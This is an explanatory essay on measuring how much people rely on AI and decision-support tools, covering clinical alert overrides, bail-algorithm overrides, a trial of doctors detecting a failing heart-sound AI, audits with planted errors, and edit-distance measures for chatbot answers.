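Doctors overrode 93% of the alerts, and 340 of the 355 overrides were justified because the alerts were irrelevant. The doctors could tell the alerts apart to some extent, since they overrode 96% of the irrelevant ones and 54% of the relevant ones. False alarms, a problem Parasuraman and Riley described, may be one reason they overrode so many relevant alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alarms can turn overriding into a habit.

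The hospital's log had classified 182 of the 382 alerts as not overridden, but the records showed that doctors had overridden at least 155 of these. In many cases, a doctor had cancelled the order after the alert and then prescribed the same drug again within 48 hours. Anyone using the log alone would have counted the cancelled order as an acceptance.

Park and colleagues deliberately chose alerts that doctors often overrode, so 93% is not the hospital-wide rate. Judging whether doctors had responded appropriately was also difficult. The reviewers' agreement scored only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

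#### Overrides that are not disagreements

An override in a log may only mean that the doctor wants more information. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports on 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The log recorded 742 as overrides, but in 650 of those the doctor said they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart, or talk to the patient. These doctors may have followed the advice later.

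Other overrides are responses to faults in the software. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists an alert that was meant for doctors admitting patients to hospital but also appeared when outpatient staff opened a record. Dismissing it does not show whether those staff would rely on a relevant warning.

Differences in acceptance rates between departments can also mislead. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about patients whose genes affect how they process common painkillers. Emergency staff accepted 96% of the alerts and rheumatologists accepted 43%. Across all departments, clinicians accepted 40% of alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before and 96% for other patients. Rheumatologists may see more patients who already take these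 drugs without trouble, in which case the gap between departments has little to do with how much each one relies on alerts.

### When nobody learns the outcome

Some overrides prevent anyone from finding out whether they were right. In many American courts, a statistical tool predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial. If the judge releases someone rated high-risk, the court can see what happens, but if the judge detains someone rated low-risk, nobody learns whether release would have been safe.

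Suppose the tool recommends releasing 100 defendants, and a judge releases 80 and detains 20. Eight of the 80 miss a court date. The 20 detained might all have missed theirs if released, or they might all have appeared. The log is the same in both cases, because detained defendants can't miss a court date. Counting the detentions as mistakes assumes the tool was right, and excluding them leaves out the overrides that need checking.

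Researchers can partly solve this problem if courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a second judge sees 100 similar defendants and releases 95, of whom 11 miss a court date. If the second judge releases everyone the first would have released and 15 more, those 15 account for the 3 extra missed dates. By detaining similar people, the first judge prevents about 3 missed dates and needlessly detains about 12 people. The comparison doesn't show what the 5 people whom both judges detain would have done if released, so researchers have to estimate their outcomes from the pattern across many judges.

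Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang used differences between judges in this way to study bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. They also estimated that most overrides by the 90% were no better than random. A court that discouraged all overrides would therefore lose some good decisions along with the bad ones.

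Many other logs have the same problem. A bank does not learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan, and a doctor who changes a prescription after an alert does not learn whether the original drug would have caused harm. Reviewers can still judge whether these decisions were reasonable given the available information.

### When the AI stops working

Organisations often want people to catch an AI's failures by overriding it. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in *npj Digital Medicine*, tested how well doctors do this. The researchers asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

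The AI's actual accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different heartbeat, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation first. The other half classified each sound themselves, then saw the recommendation and decided whether to change their answer.

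| | First ten recordings | Last ten recordings |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 90% | 0% |
| Participants' accuracy with the AI | 81% | 58% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.40 | 3.03 |

Because there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last ten recordings, every correct answer to those recordings was an override. Participants overrode 58% of these recommendations and accepted 42%. Among those who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, the accuracy of their first answers did not change significantly over the experiment, so harder recordings are unlikely to explain the decline.

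Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Participants' confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, which suggests that some may have doubted themselves instead of the system.

In the last ten recordings, participants who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The groups were small, so the true effect of answering first could be anywhere from about 27 percentage points worse to 2 points better. The trial doesn't support the idea that recording an initial answer makes people better at catching a failing AI, but initial answers are still useful for measuring reliance.

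The failure was unusually fast and complete, and the participants had no patient to examine. Real faults may be subtler, and doctors may be tired or busy. But doctors can usually order another test, which the participants could not do.

### Override rates as evidence of oversight

Regulators increasingly expect people to check AI outputs. BMJ Future Health (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve these outputs before acting on them. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, explains that facilities must appoint qualified people to supervise each high-risk system, with the authority to intervene. An organisation might cite its override rate as proof that these supervisors are doing their job.

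The heart-sound trial shows why that would be weak evidence. Doctors accepted 42% of the recommendations from a system that was always wrong, and most did not notice the problem. An auditor who saw only the 58% override rate might have concluded that they were checking the AI carefully.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Participants missed the first standard when the AI was 90% accurate and the second when it was 60% accurate or less. The override rate doesn't measure either one, so an organisation has to choose a standard and test people's performance against it.

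A low override rate is equally ambiguous, because the overrides could be careful or random. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a correct acceptance rate. Schoeffer and colleagues treat an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy as a sign of over-reliance. An organisation can apply this test only if it knows the system's current accuracy, and a figure from before deployment may be out of date.

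Changes in the override rate can be more informative. At the start of the heart-sound trial, participants using the AI were 81% accurate and the AI itself was 90% accurate, so they could have overridden at most 29% of its recommendations. By the end they were overriding 58%. A hospital that combined records from all its doctors might notice such a rise even if few individual doctors suspected a fault. Schlicker and colleagues also argue that hospitals and developers may be better able than a busy doctor to spot malfunctions, because they can monitor many cases at once.

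A falling override rate might mean that the AI has improved or that reviewers have stopped paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend also tracking how long people spend on each review. If they spend less time as the work becomes more complex, fatigue is a more likely explanation. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) advises auditors to check reasons for rejection, review times and training, and to examine individual cases, because a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight.

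In the most direct test that Mitchell and colleagues propose, an organisation plants known errors in the AI's output and counts how many of them reviewers catch. The correct answers are known for these cases, whereas most logs don't record them. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted errors, their long-run rate could still be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, so an organisation needs many tests to judge one person. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, and someone must remove any that the reviewer misses before they cause harm.

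*READY or Not* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI agents in companies, treating the success rate of human review as a quantity to measure or openly assume. Either is safer than assuming that review works just because a rule requires it.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers may use these measurements for surveillance or to evaluate employees. If a company rewards a high override rate, reviewers can meet the target by rejecting good predictions, and if it rewards speed, they can approve everything. Rewarding reviewers for catching wrong predictions without rejecting correct ones is safer.

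### Answers that are partly right

Acceptance and override rates don't work well for chatbots, because a chatbot may give a sound argument for a bad recommendation, or discuss two options without choosing either. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether someone who accepts the argument but not the recommendation has relied on the chatbot.

Instead of counting acceptances, researchers can measure edit distance, the number of characters someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a score from 0 for identical texts to 1 for completely different ones. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing a user's draft with the final version. Researchers can also compare the AI's text with the final version to see how much the user kept.

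Edit distance measures changes in wording, which may have little to do with changes in meaning. If a doctor changes "The patient should take 5 mg daily." to "The patient should take 50 mg daily.", the normalised edit distance is only 1/36, or about 3%, but the dose is ten times higher. If someone rewrites every sentence but keeps all the AI's claims, the edit distance will be high even though they relied heavily on the AI. Ibrahim and colleagues also propose software that scores similarity in meaning, but it may still rate the two dosage sentences as nearly the same.

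Counting which parts of an answer people accept can be more informative than logging the whole answer as "accepted with edits". Suppose an AI's report makes ten factual claims, eight right and two wrong, and the user keeps seven of the right ones and one of the wrong ones. They have accepted 88% of the correct claims and 50% of the incorrect ones. Researchers still have to decide how to divide the text into claims and whether some matter more than others, since a wrong dose is much more serious than a wrong page number.

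In a long conversation, the AI may also influence the user before there is any text to accept. An early suggestion might determine which options the user considers, even if the user keeps none of its wording. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore recommend following how people's ideas change from one message to the next. This works better if users write down their own view before the conversation starts.

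#### Source checking and follow-up questions

Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest recording whether people open the AI's sources and ask follow-up questions. Someone who uses most of an answer without verifying anything may be relying on it too much, even if the answer happens to be correct. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether reviewers ask for more information when a decision has more serious consequences.

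These signals are ambiguous. A user may skip the sources because they already know the answer, or open one without reading it. They may ask a follow-up question because they doubt the first answer, or because they accept it and want more detail. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that some people treat the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, so providing sources may increase reliance even among people who never open them.

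What people check also matters. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people with higher trust scores used the AI's own explanations somewhat more often and the underlying evidence less often. A log that counted both kinds of clicks as "checking" would not show whether people read the AI's argument for its answer or looked at independent evidence.

For advice with no single correct answer, Ibrahim and colleagues recommend measuring whether people achieved what they wanted. They define over-reliance as relying on the AI and failing to reach the goal, and under-reliance as failing without the AI when only relying on it would have worked. Measuring under-reliance again requires a missing outcome, because someone who ignores career advice never learns where it would have led. Outcomes that can be observed may take weeks to appear, after the conversation log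 has ended. Researchers can contact users later, but those who reply may have had better or worse results than those who don't.
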